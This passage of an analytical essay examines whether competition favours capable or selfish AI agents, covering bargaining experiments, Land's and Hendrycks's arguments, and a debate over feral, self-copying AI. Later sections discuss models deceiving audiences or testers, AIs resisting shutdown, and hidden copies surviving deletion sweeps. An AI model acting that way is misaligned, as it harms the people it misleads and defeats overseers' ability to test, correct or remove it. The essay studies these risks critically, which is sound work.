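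Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all cooperated fully and 40 if all were selfish, including 20 tokens set aside for rewards and punishments. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, earned 48.1. OpenAI's o1-mini, which does, contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 percent of its decisions and earned 39.8, about what it would earn if all the agents were selfish.

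However, each group seems to have contained copies of a single model, so the selfish agents were exploiting one another. A mixed group might turn out differently. If six agents contributed everything and the seventh contributed nothing, the game's payoff rule would give the seventh about 67 tokens and each of the others about 47, before any punishment. If agents that earned more were copied more, the selfish type would spread within the group, even though groups made up entirely of that type do badly.

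A little punishment could stop this. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the offender, so if all six contributors spent one token each, the seventh agent would end up with about 49, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. But GPT-4o almost never punished anyone. The study's most cooperative models relied heavily on rewards, and a selfish newcomer might find a group like that easy to exploit. People used punishment more than reward in the original experiment on which the researchers based their game.

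### Bargaining between unequal agents

Bargaining provides the clearest tests of whether weaker agents lose, because any dollar one side gains on the price comes from the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of electronic goods, vehicles and real estate. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget, which ranged from well below that cost to well above the retail price. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself. Each negotiation ended with a deal, a refusal or the 30-round limit.

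To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared deals that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, made with itself and deals it made with three weaker models. They used 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak sellers received 7 to 14 percent less than the strong seller, while weak buyers paid only 1 to 2 percent more than the strong buyer. In the other pairings too, replacing the seller's model usually changed the price much more than replacing the buyer's.

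A 14 percent lower price can wipe out most of the profit for a seller with thin margins. If a shop buys an item for $80 and usually sells it for $100, a price of $86 cuts the profit from $20 to $6. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller. But a tougher bargainer doesn't necessarily make more money. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed relatively few deals, which held down its total earnings.

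Zhu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent partly because it had bargained well in the same experiment, so it isn't surprising that its opponents did worse. Their test of six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model is better because they didn't pick the strong agents by how well they bargained. The versions ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger ones generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

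Weak agents also harmed the people they worked for without being outwitted. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the main experiment exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some weak buyer agents told the seller how much they could spend and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. These losses begin with an agent that can't follow its instructions, though a stronger opponent could exploit that behavior.

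That experiment used real products and retail prices, but nobody bought or sold anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose trades the employees carried out.

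Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. So the same person, selling the same things, could have a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly 12 or 13 percent of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better opportunities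 rather than from haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners.

The weaker side therefore lost, but by amounts that seem small next to Ada's lead over Ben. Ada's advantage became overwhelming because she and Ben staked everything again each round. A trading firm that repeatedly traded all its money on terms 2 percent worse than its rivals' would fall behind in the same way. After 50 trades it would have about 36 percent as much as a rival that started with the same amount. A family that sells an old bicycle once a year would lose a few dollars each time, but the loss wouldn't make its next sale any worse. It would also still have $38 from the sale.

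Few of the employees seem to have noticed that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to show that people can't tell the results apart. Even if people prefer the stronger agent's results 61 percent of the time, a standard test on 28 people would detect it only about one time in six.

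The fairness ratings are easier to explain. The owner could see that $38 was a reasonable price for a broken bicycle, but could not tell from the sale that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic could measure the difference because it had sold the same things several times with different agents. Someone in an ordinary market sells a bicycle once, and would have to compare many people's sales to discover that a weak agent was costing them money.

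## Would the agents that last be those that seek more intelligence?

Ada and Ben reasoned to get money, and the agents in Anthropic's market reasoned to get good prices. None of them needed to value reasoning for itself. In his blog post *Against Orthogonality*, the British philosopher Nick Land claims that such agents would eventually lose, because an intelligence that works on improving itself will outcompete one that pursues any other goal. If he is right, the agents that last will not only be capable but will also want more intelligence above everything else.

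### How means become ends

Land has written about self-building machines for decades. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he described capitalism in 1993 as an invasion by an artificial intelligence from the future, which was assembling itself out of mankind. His later argument about goals starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would share certain means, such as self-preservation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called these means "drives", and Bostrom regards them as serving some further end.

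Land denies that there is a further end. In the central passage, which the blogger Pollack reproduces in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is evolutionary: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors find calories, but sweetness has become an end in itself, and people now drink sweetened water that has no calories. Land thinks intelligence, which improves every other means, will also become an end.

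Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible, and the sugar example fits it. But evolution has turned many means into ends, including sex, status and the company of children. An animal such as a deer needs these appetites partly because it can't reason about its needs. It isn't obvious that an agent that can work out what it needs would have to go through the same process.

### The argument step by step

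*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller version of Land's case. It focuses on the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The author grants that such an agent could exist and that intelligence doesn't make anyone moral, but questions whether an agent with a goal like that would last.

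1. An agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, because it has to express them in its own concepts, and learning changes those concepts.
2. A fixed, simple goal therefore carries a translation cost. The paperclip maximizer must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its physics improves, and must resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
3. An agent that values intelligence and open options for themselves avoids most of this cost.
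4. Intelligence helps everywhere. A claw or a shell suits one way of life, while intelligence is "fitness across niches".
5. Competition continues for long enough, in varied enough surroundings, for these advantages to decide who survives.
6. So the survivors will increasingly be agents that pursue intelligence for its own sake.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the survivors will be kind. The author writes that a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive", and tells a commenter that peaceful coexistence is not part of the argument. Someone who accepts all six steps still has good reason to worry about the vulnerability claim.

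### Learning unsettles goals without choosing new ones

The first step is partly right. Suppose a captain who believes the earth is flat vows always to sail straight home. When she learns that it is round, "straight" could mean two things. She could take the shortest path over the globe, which usually means changing her compass bearing as she goes, or she could hold one bearing and travel further. She has to revise her vow, and she can't work out which version to adopt by learning more geography.

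Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis fits the captain's case. Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as independent, while Land holds that goals converge as intelligence rises. Taylor thinks the truth lies between these views. Goals change with intelligence because learning forces agents to revise the concepts in which they state their goals, and thinking exposes inconsistencies in what they want. But agents needn't all end up with the same goal, since the standard theory of rational choice requires an agent's preferences to be consistent and leaves open which outcomes it prefers.

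Taylor guesses that the angle is only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, though she isn't sure what the number means. The LessWrong author accepts her point that beliefs and goals can't be cleanly separated, and adds that the changes lead towards more intelligence.

The evidence that goals shift towards intelligence comes from human history. An urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has helped produce rockets and abstract mathematics. These goals broadened as people learned more. But the same list of examples includes people who ruin their lives over chess. A grandmaster who gives up everything for the game is very intelligent but has a narrow goal. Human history therefore gives good support to Taylor's claim that goals shift, but much less to the claim that they shift towards intelligence.

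### Wanting intelligence as a means

The usual objection to the second and third steps is that the paperclip maximizer can pursue intelligence just as hard as an agent that loves it. It could spend its first million years collecting energy, building computers and studying physics. It wouldn't need an exact definition of a paperclip until it began making them, and it could leave its original instructions untouched until then.

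The author concedes that an agent can seek intelligence purely as a means, but replies that it must also keep its motives intact through many changes in how it understands the world. That is a fair point, though its importance depends on how much the effort costs. Suppose it slows the paperclip maximizer's growth by a fraction c. After a rival without this burden has doubled n times from the same starting size, the paperclip maximizer's size relative to the rival's is

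2⁻ᶜⁿ

An agent that began with one gram of matter would need fewer than 190 doublings to reach the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. By then, the paperclip maximizer would be about 27 percent as large as its rival if c is 1 percent, and 88 percent as large if c is 0.1 percent. A rival nearly four times its size might destroy it, but slower growth alone wouldn't. The author gives no estimate of c, so we can't tell whether it is large enough to decide which agent survives.

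An agent that seeks more intelligence also has a translation problem. It has to decide, for example, whether a billion small programs that work together are more intelligent than one large program, and whether a faster mind counts as a better one. Its answers may change as it learns more about minds. Nobody has shown that intelligence is a clearer concept than a paperclip, though it may turn out to be.

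A better argument for valuing a means directly is that it makes an agent pursue the means more reliably. Someone who loves running will go out in the rain more often than someone who runs on her doctor's orders. The runner who loves it doesn't have to justify each run, so she won't talk herself out of one with a bad argument. Similarly, an AI that loved learning might keep learning when a more calculating one wrongly decided to stop. But love of running helps most when people are tempted to stay at home or can't see the benefit. An agent that plans well and carries out its plans has less need for that kind of motivation, and Land's claim is about the most intelligent agents.

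### When thinking stops paying

Thinking also takes resources, as the guppies with large brains showed. Suppose an agent spends a share s of its resources on thinking and the rest on gathering more, and that its growth rate is proportional to

s⁰·² (1 − s)⁰·⁸

An agent grows fastest when s is 0.2, so one that wants intelligence only as a means would stop there. One that also wants it for its own sake might go on to 0.4, where it would grow about 9 percent more slowly. By the time the first agent had doubled fifty times, the second would be about a twentieth of its size. These numbers are invented, but a similar slowdown appears whenever extra thinking eventually brings in less than it uses up.

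In the discussion of the post, a defender of Land's claim replied that intelligence means being able to think hard when it helps, not all the time, so a sensible agent that values intelligence for its own sake wouldn't put too many resources into it. This may be true, but it concedes most of the claim. An agent that acquires intelligence only as far as it is useful behaves exactly like one that wants intelligence as a means. Selection acts on behavior, so it can't favor one motive over the other unless they lead agents to act differently. If the agent that values intelligence for its own sake does act differently, by acquiring more than is useful, it is at a disadvantage.

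Ants pose a problem for the fourth step. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants are very successful because they fit their particular surroundings closely. Ant-like agents might do even better in software, where small programs could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful parts from one another. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us to rule the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. But the competition claim is about outlasting or outnumbering other agents, and being able to destroy ants doesn't show that we would do either. The answer fits the vulnerability claim much better.

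Another participant described machines, which he called locusts, with just enough intelligence to copy themselves, spread between the stars and consume whatever energy they found. Greater intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, such as coal and uranium, but if the sources eventually run out, the locusts might crowd out more intelligent agents. Taylor replied that a fleet with good strategists should defeat a larger fleet without them. She may be right, but an army with good generals still consists mostly of soldiers, so a competitive future could contain a few very intelligent agents and an immense number of simple ones.

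### An agent with no rivals

The fifth step fails if a singleton ends the competition between agents. A paperclip maximizer would then only need to be ahead at the moment when the leader could end the competition, rather than stay ahead forever. The author calls this objection the real crux and offers two answers.

The first is that holding power is demanding. A singleton would have to repair itself, police its descendants, watch for anything new and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. This is a good reason to expect a singleton to stay intelligent, but a poor reason to expect it to value intelligence more than its original goal. A collector who owns one precious painting may have to buy better alarms as burglars improve, but he still cares more about the painting than the alarms. A singleton would also have no rivals left to outcompete it for keeping its original goal.

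The author's second answer is that the story requires an agent clever enough to conquer the world but too oblivious to notice that its goal is an accident of training. But the agent could notice this and keep pursuing the goal. Parents can know that evolution gave them their love for their children because it helped to spread genes, and still love them just as much. The author has already granted that no argument compels every possible mind, so learning where a goal came from can't compel every mind to drop it.

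A singleton might still lose its goal through errors. If the goal were a text kept in three places, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in a century, the chance that at least two copies were corrupted would be about 0.03 percent. Regularly correcting any copy that differed from the other two could preserve the text for a very long time. The author doubts that real AI systems would store their goals so neatly, and today's neural networks don't keep theirs in a separate file that could be copied and checked. But an error could change a singleton's goal in any direction, and without competition nothing would favour the errors that led towards intelligence.

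So the case for Land's prediction depends on rivalry continuing. The author largely accepts this, and lists a singleton that locked in a simple goal early among the outcomes that would count against the post's view. Another is agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seekers in complex environments. The simple Bayesian program that did so well in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments isn't an example of this, because the prisoner's dilemma is hardly a complex environment and none of the players sought intelligence for its own sake.

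### What competition might remove

Bostrom (2004) worried about a different result of unending competition in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He accepted that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation, but asked whether they would contain anything we care about. In one of his scenarios, people have copied their minds onto computers and begin to replace parts of their own thinking with standard modules that work better. Someone might buy a module for arithmetic, then language, then planning. Eventually the economy might be full of advanced technology but contain no conscious beings. In a second scenario, the minds remain conscious, but the ones that prosper do only repetitive work.

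Humor, love, dancing and games may have helped our ancestors survive and find mates, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would stay useful. Agents that spend part of their resources on such things are like Ada when she spent more than Ben. Suppose one community reinvests everything and grows by 5 percent a year, while another also pays for music and holidays and grows by 4 percent. If they start equal, the second will hold less than 1 percent of their combined total after 500 years, even though it will have kept growing, like the Bs in the broth.

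In Bostrom's model, thinking for its own sake is a hobby, like dancing. Someone who proves theorems because they are beautiful spends time that a rival could use to expand. Land expects competition to favour love of intelligence, but Bostrom's model suggests that competition would remove such hobbies wherever they stopped helping agents compete.

Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination could prevent this. In the example above, a yearly levy of about 1 percent on the wealth of the faster community would keep the two shares equal. But a single group that escaped the levy could keep growing at 5 percent until it outweighed everyone else. The coordination would have to cover every serious competitor and begin before any of them became strong enough to refuse. Bostrom thought this would require a singleton, which could be a dictator or a world government under a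 constitution.

This is an alternative to Land's future, because it would change what competition rewards. It is also dangerous, because the power to stop every rival from growing could protect a paperclip maximizer instead of music and holidays. Less capable agents would then depend on the goals of whoever held that power.

### From "will win" to "should win"

Even if Land's prediction were correct, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help it come true. People can predict that a disease will spread without helping it spread. Yet some technologists go from claiming that growth will win to claiming that people should side with it. *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts that by 2022, some people in Silicon Valley were arguing under the name "effective accelerationism" for removing political and moral checks on technology. The investor Marc Andreessen later wrote a manifesto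 calling for deliberately driving technological development "to ensure the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever".

The spiral needs supporters only if it isn't certain to continue, and in that case they have to explain why its continuing would be good. They could argue that technology makes people healthier and richer. That may be a strong argument for many technologies, but it doesn't depend on Land's prediction, and it doesn't support growth that leaves people dead or powerless.

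A more radical answer is that intelligence is good in itself, whoever has it. The LessWrong author leans this way and suggests that richer minds could go on creating beauty and understanding without humans at the centre. But competition could also produce a universe of nearly mindless machines that consume everything, like locusts. Someone who would call that a bad outcome is judging the future by a standard other than victory, and can apply the same standard to intelligent winners. It would be consistent to call the outcome good because the machines had won, but few people would agree.

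Land also tries to show that nobody can reasonably refuse more intelligence. In his essay *Will-to-Think*, he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in unforeseeable ways. Land argues that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence, and that we can't think about whether to do that without already relying on thought. But using reason to examine a choice doesn't make reason the highest goal, just as studying a map doesn't commit someone to travelling. Gandhi could also look for a slower way to become wiser that put less of his character at risk. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against Land by Triple Ampersand, accuses him of shielding his position from reasons. That criticism is fair if he treats every objection as further proof that we must trust intelligence.

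Pollack replies that if there are no purposes above nature, as Land believes, then nature's winners have no special authority either, and people may choose their own goals. Pollack suggests self-mastery, a harmonious society or love of one's neighbor, and sides with what Land dismisses as "monkey business".

Some people may still want to help the likely winner, hoping to share its success. An investor who backs a growing company can expect a dividend because the law makes the company treat shareholders alike. Land's argument includes no similar protection for humans who help build an agent that cares only about becoming more intelligent. The agent would have a reason to reward them only while they were useful.

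## Does natural selection act on AI systems, and what does it favour?

Land's prediction concerned a competition that might last for millions of years. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks worries about one that has already begun, between the companies and armed forces that build and use AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this competition will shape AI systems as natural selection shapes animals, and that the most influential systems will probably be selfish. Like Land's defenders, Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximizer would do badly against rivals that weren't obsessed with paperclips. But he expects the winners to be good at spreading themselves, whether or not they value intelligence.

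### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data. Some spread more than others because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them.

Hendrycks then argues that competition will decide which AI systems spread. Companies give work to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. At first somebody checks the results, but after a year without a serious mistake the checking looks like a waste of money, and a company that keeps doing it may fall behind one that stops. He sees a similar pattern in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Its successors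 taught themselves, and even their makers don't fully understand how they work. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because the new systems performed better.

The next step in the argument is that selection favours selfish traits. Suppose one company orders its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival only orders its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent that a hospital can't run without will also outlast one that the hospital can easily switch off. Nobody has to intend either result. Selfish traits could also spread quickly, because selection depends on the number of generations, and AI systems might go through many generations in the time it takes to raise a child.

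By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother will then mate again sooner. So is an AI that does a clerk's job and leaves him unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even includes an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. This definition is so broad that a popular spreadsheet program would qualify if it put bookkeepers out of work, so it is easy to believe that competition favours selfishness of this kind. The vulnerability claim requires competition to favour a narrower and more harmful kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

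### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants raise young that aren't their own. Hendrycks argues that none of the main mechanisms proposed to explain altruism would make AIs kind to people.

Reciprocity is one explanation for cooperation. A bat that shares its meal may need help from other bats later. But AIs far more capable than humans would gain little from our help. People rarely cooperate with ravens for the same reason, since ravens have so little to offer us.

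Another is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping a relative if

r b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. For a full sister r is one half, so helping her pays if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states this rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Between a person and an AI, r is close to zero, so hardly any benefit would be large enough. AIs copied from one another would be close relatives, and kinship might lead them to favour each other over us.

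Groups of cooperators can also defeat groups of selfish individuals. But once people slow an AI team down, an AI-only team would beat one that includes people. Finally, very intelligent AIs might discover that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs choose to act on them.

None of these explains why a sheepdog is safe around a shepherd's children. The dog is safe because shepherds bred from dogs whose behaviour they liked, not because it is related to the children or has reflected on morality. Hendrycks discusses this kind of selection in an appendix, where he argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection in practice. His critics think this argument is his main mistake.

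### Which way does selection push?

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, had relied on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. One of the two assumptions Cowen wanted in a model was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He observed that few people want a ruthless assistant, though some might want a ruthless trading program.

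Cowen's second assumption was that people can make contracts with AIs that give them reasons to behave well. For example, a landlord who can't watch a tenant farmer could charge a fixed rent and let him keep the rest of the harvest. If the tenant doesn't mind risk, he will work as hard as he would on his own land. Cowen thinks similar arrangements might work with AIs for a while. The AI would have to want something people can give it, and people would still have to be able to withhold it.

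Hendrycks does cite a piece of mathematics, the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term on the right is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how much the copies differ from the originals.

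Suppose there are 50 cautious agents, which never break the law, and 50 reckless ones, which break it when they can get away with it. The trait z is 1 for a reckless agent and 0 for a cautious one. If companies make one copy of each cautious agent and an average of 1.2 copies of each reckless one, the first term is 0.05. Dividing this by 1.1, the average number of copies per agent, gives the change in the reckless share, which rises from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent. If developers also find a tenth of the reckless copies and retrain them to be cautious, the second term is −0.06, which outweighs the first, and the reckless share instead falls from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

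The equation applies equally well whether AIs are becoming more reckless or more cautious. Hendrycks is right that selection acts on AI systems, but its direction depends on which systems people copy and what they change when they do. The more precise conditions in his appendix, which follow Godfrey-Smith, assume that copying doesn't push the trait in a particular direction, but retraining does.

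*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) offers something like an answer to Cowen's request by formally modelling human and AI populations, though several of its parameters remain difficult to estimate.

### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks establishes natural selection among AI systems in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts the results of a much narrower process in which nobody does the selecting. Blind selection made lions ruthless, while dog breeders often produced the opposite by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding.

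In Godfrey-Smith's framework, evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several scales. In the most Darwinian cases, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps that nobody planned. AI development is far from this. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps, and companies borrow ideas from rivals, so there are no clean lines of descent. Above all, people choose with some foresight what to build and release, and they have mostly wanted systems that are helpful and obedient. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

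Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the results of domestication depend on what the breeders want. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army might want AIs that are good at killing.

But competing breeders might produce something none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich argue that this isn't inevitable, since flying became much safer even though airlines competed fiercely. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might fail, and because engineers understand its workings less well than those of planes or reactors. Plant breeders once had the same difficulty and occasionally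 produced poisonous potatoes.

Competition is much less likely to make AI safe when the people choosing it aren't the people it could harm. Air passengers have an unusually good reason to demand safety, because a crash could kill them. But if a company buys an AI to write its advertisements and the AI misleads people, the company may gain while its customers are harmed.

### Training models to win an audience

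An experiment on persuasion provides some evidence about what competition rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to do better in simulated contests to sell products, win elections and attract attention on social media. The models became more successful and less honest.

| Contest | Gain in success | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
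| Winning elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The increases are relative, so their importance depends on how common dishonesty was to begin with. If 2 posts in 100 had contained disinformation, a rise of 188.6 percent would bring that to almost 6. The misbehaviour appeared even when El and Zou had explicitly told the models to be truthful.

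This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce traits nobody asked for. People ran the training and chose to reward success with an audience, which also produced dishonesty. This happened without blind selection or any escape from human control. Developers could reward honesty too, but a company that did so might lose some of the extra sales.

The result is weaker support for his conclusion about selfish AIs. The contests were simulations, and the models learned to mislead an audience on behalf of a seller or candidate. These figures don't indicate that the models learned to protect themselves or resist their owners.

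### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper distinguishes breeder selection from ecosystem selection, much as Boudry and Friederich do. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three accept that keeping control as breeders do makes a catastrophe less likely, but they doubt that people will keep it.

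One of their examples of ecosystem selection is Tierra, a contained digital world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone planning it, the world filled with parasites, and then with parasites that lived on those parasites. The team thinks some current research is slowly moving towards this kind of selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, tests the result, and uses improved programs to make further improvements.

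In an online reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that human researchers chose the coding tests that determine which of these programs have offspring. Boudry seems to be right about this example. A system can design its own successors and still be domesticated, as long as people decide which ones to keep. Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

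The three have a better objection to the comparison with farm animals. People have bred cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait makes them harder to control. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control other animals. Successful breeding would therefore shrink the advantage that the breeder relies on.

Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for better play for decades. They now easily beat every grandmaster, yet they have become no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

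The chess comparison is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring ambition, but the objection was about what people could do if an AI did misbehave. A more capable AI may be no more inclined to escape its restrictions than a less capable one, but it is more likely to work out how. Chess programs don't tell us much about this risk, because being good at chess doesn't help a program copy files or deceive an engineer. Developers now select AI agents for writing software and carrying out plans on computers, and those skills would help.

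### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also question how far the companies control the breeding. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, which lets anyone copy and modify the models. A company may select for docility, but a website may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers.

Boudry replies that this is how people domesticated dogs. Thousands of owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog without a central plan. He argues that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. He says the criminal's AI is dangerous because a criminal wanted it that way, just as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted to sell more of them.

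He is probably right that many breeders won't all produce the same type. But if one dangerous type is enough to cause a disaster, variety raises the risk. If each of 1,000 independent developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one did. We can assign blame by tracing the harm back to human intentions, but that doesn't make the victims any safer.

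### What happens after an escape

If AIs began to copy themselves freely, attempts to remove them could favour those that are harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to the use of antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose there are a million feral AI copies, 100 of which are good at hiding. Each time defenders sweep the internet, they delete 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. The hidden copies' share of the population rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent after one sweep, 20 percent after two and 93 percent after three. Deleting every copy would prevent this selection, but complete eradication is rare. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

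Boudry accepts this reasoning but doubts that it leads to catastrophe. He says the computer virus is the closest thing we have to feral AI. Virus writers have fought security engineers for decades. A new virus may gain a temporary advantage, and some viruses alter their own code, but the defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. He expects obedient AIs to help people hunt down the feral ones.

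The comparison with computer viruses gives reasonable grounds for hope, but it is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich's own paper lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution, because they copy themselves without varying. The long contest over viruses has mostly been between human attackers and human defenders. It shows that defenders can keep up with people who write new viruses, but it is weaker evidence about programs that could rewrite themselves intelligently.

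Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges one exception, that people hunted several species of large mammal to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas we would have domesticated AIs on our side. His reassurance therefore depends on those AIs being numerous, capable and reliably loyal.

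### The July exchange

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They began with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when serious and irreversible damage is possible. Since experts disagree about AI, and some think society could collapse, the three want people to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

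In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this principle counts the risks of acting but ignores the harm done by holding back. Fear of nuclear power, for example, led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed people. He allows that a truly catastrophic risk might justify a special rule, but doubts that the experts in question understand what it takes for a system to have goals. His criticism of the principle is sound, but it is a weak objection to precautions that require little sacrifice. One example is not releasing programs that copy themselves, because society would lose very little without them.

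The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system behaves disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 percent chance of missing the problem. With ten million uses a day, the disaster would happen about ten times a day. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But a breeder who misjudged a dog usually ended up with one bad dog, while a popular AI model may have millions of copies with the same hidden fault.

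Deception would make testing harder still. Müller and colleagues think AIs that deceive people could gain power over them and use it to obtain further abilities, such as copying themselves with variations. Boudry denies that a language model gains anything by deceiving, since its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. (The next section considers whether such behaviour reflects real drives.) He adds that developers respond to deception by retraining, and his earlier essay cites evidence that newer models do better on tests of good behaviour. That is encouraging, but retraining removes only the deception that developers notice. If tests catch clumsy deception but miss skilled deception, both honest models and skilled deceivers will pass, and developers won't be able to tell them apart.

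Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers as evidence of how close the danger is. They grant that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Being able to copy themselves doesn't make AIs feral, and Boudry is right that they have no history of surviving in the wild. But it is one of the abilities a feral population would need, so the tests weaken the argument that AIs are safely domesticated.

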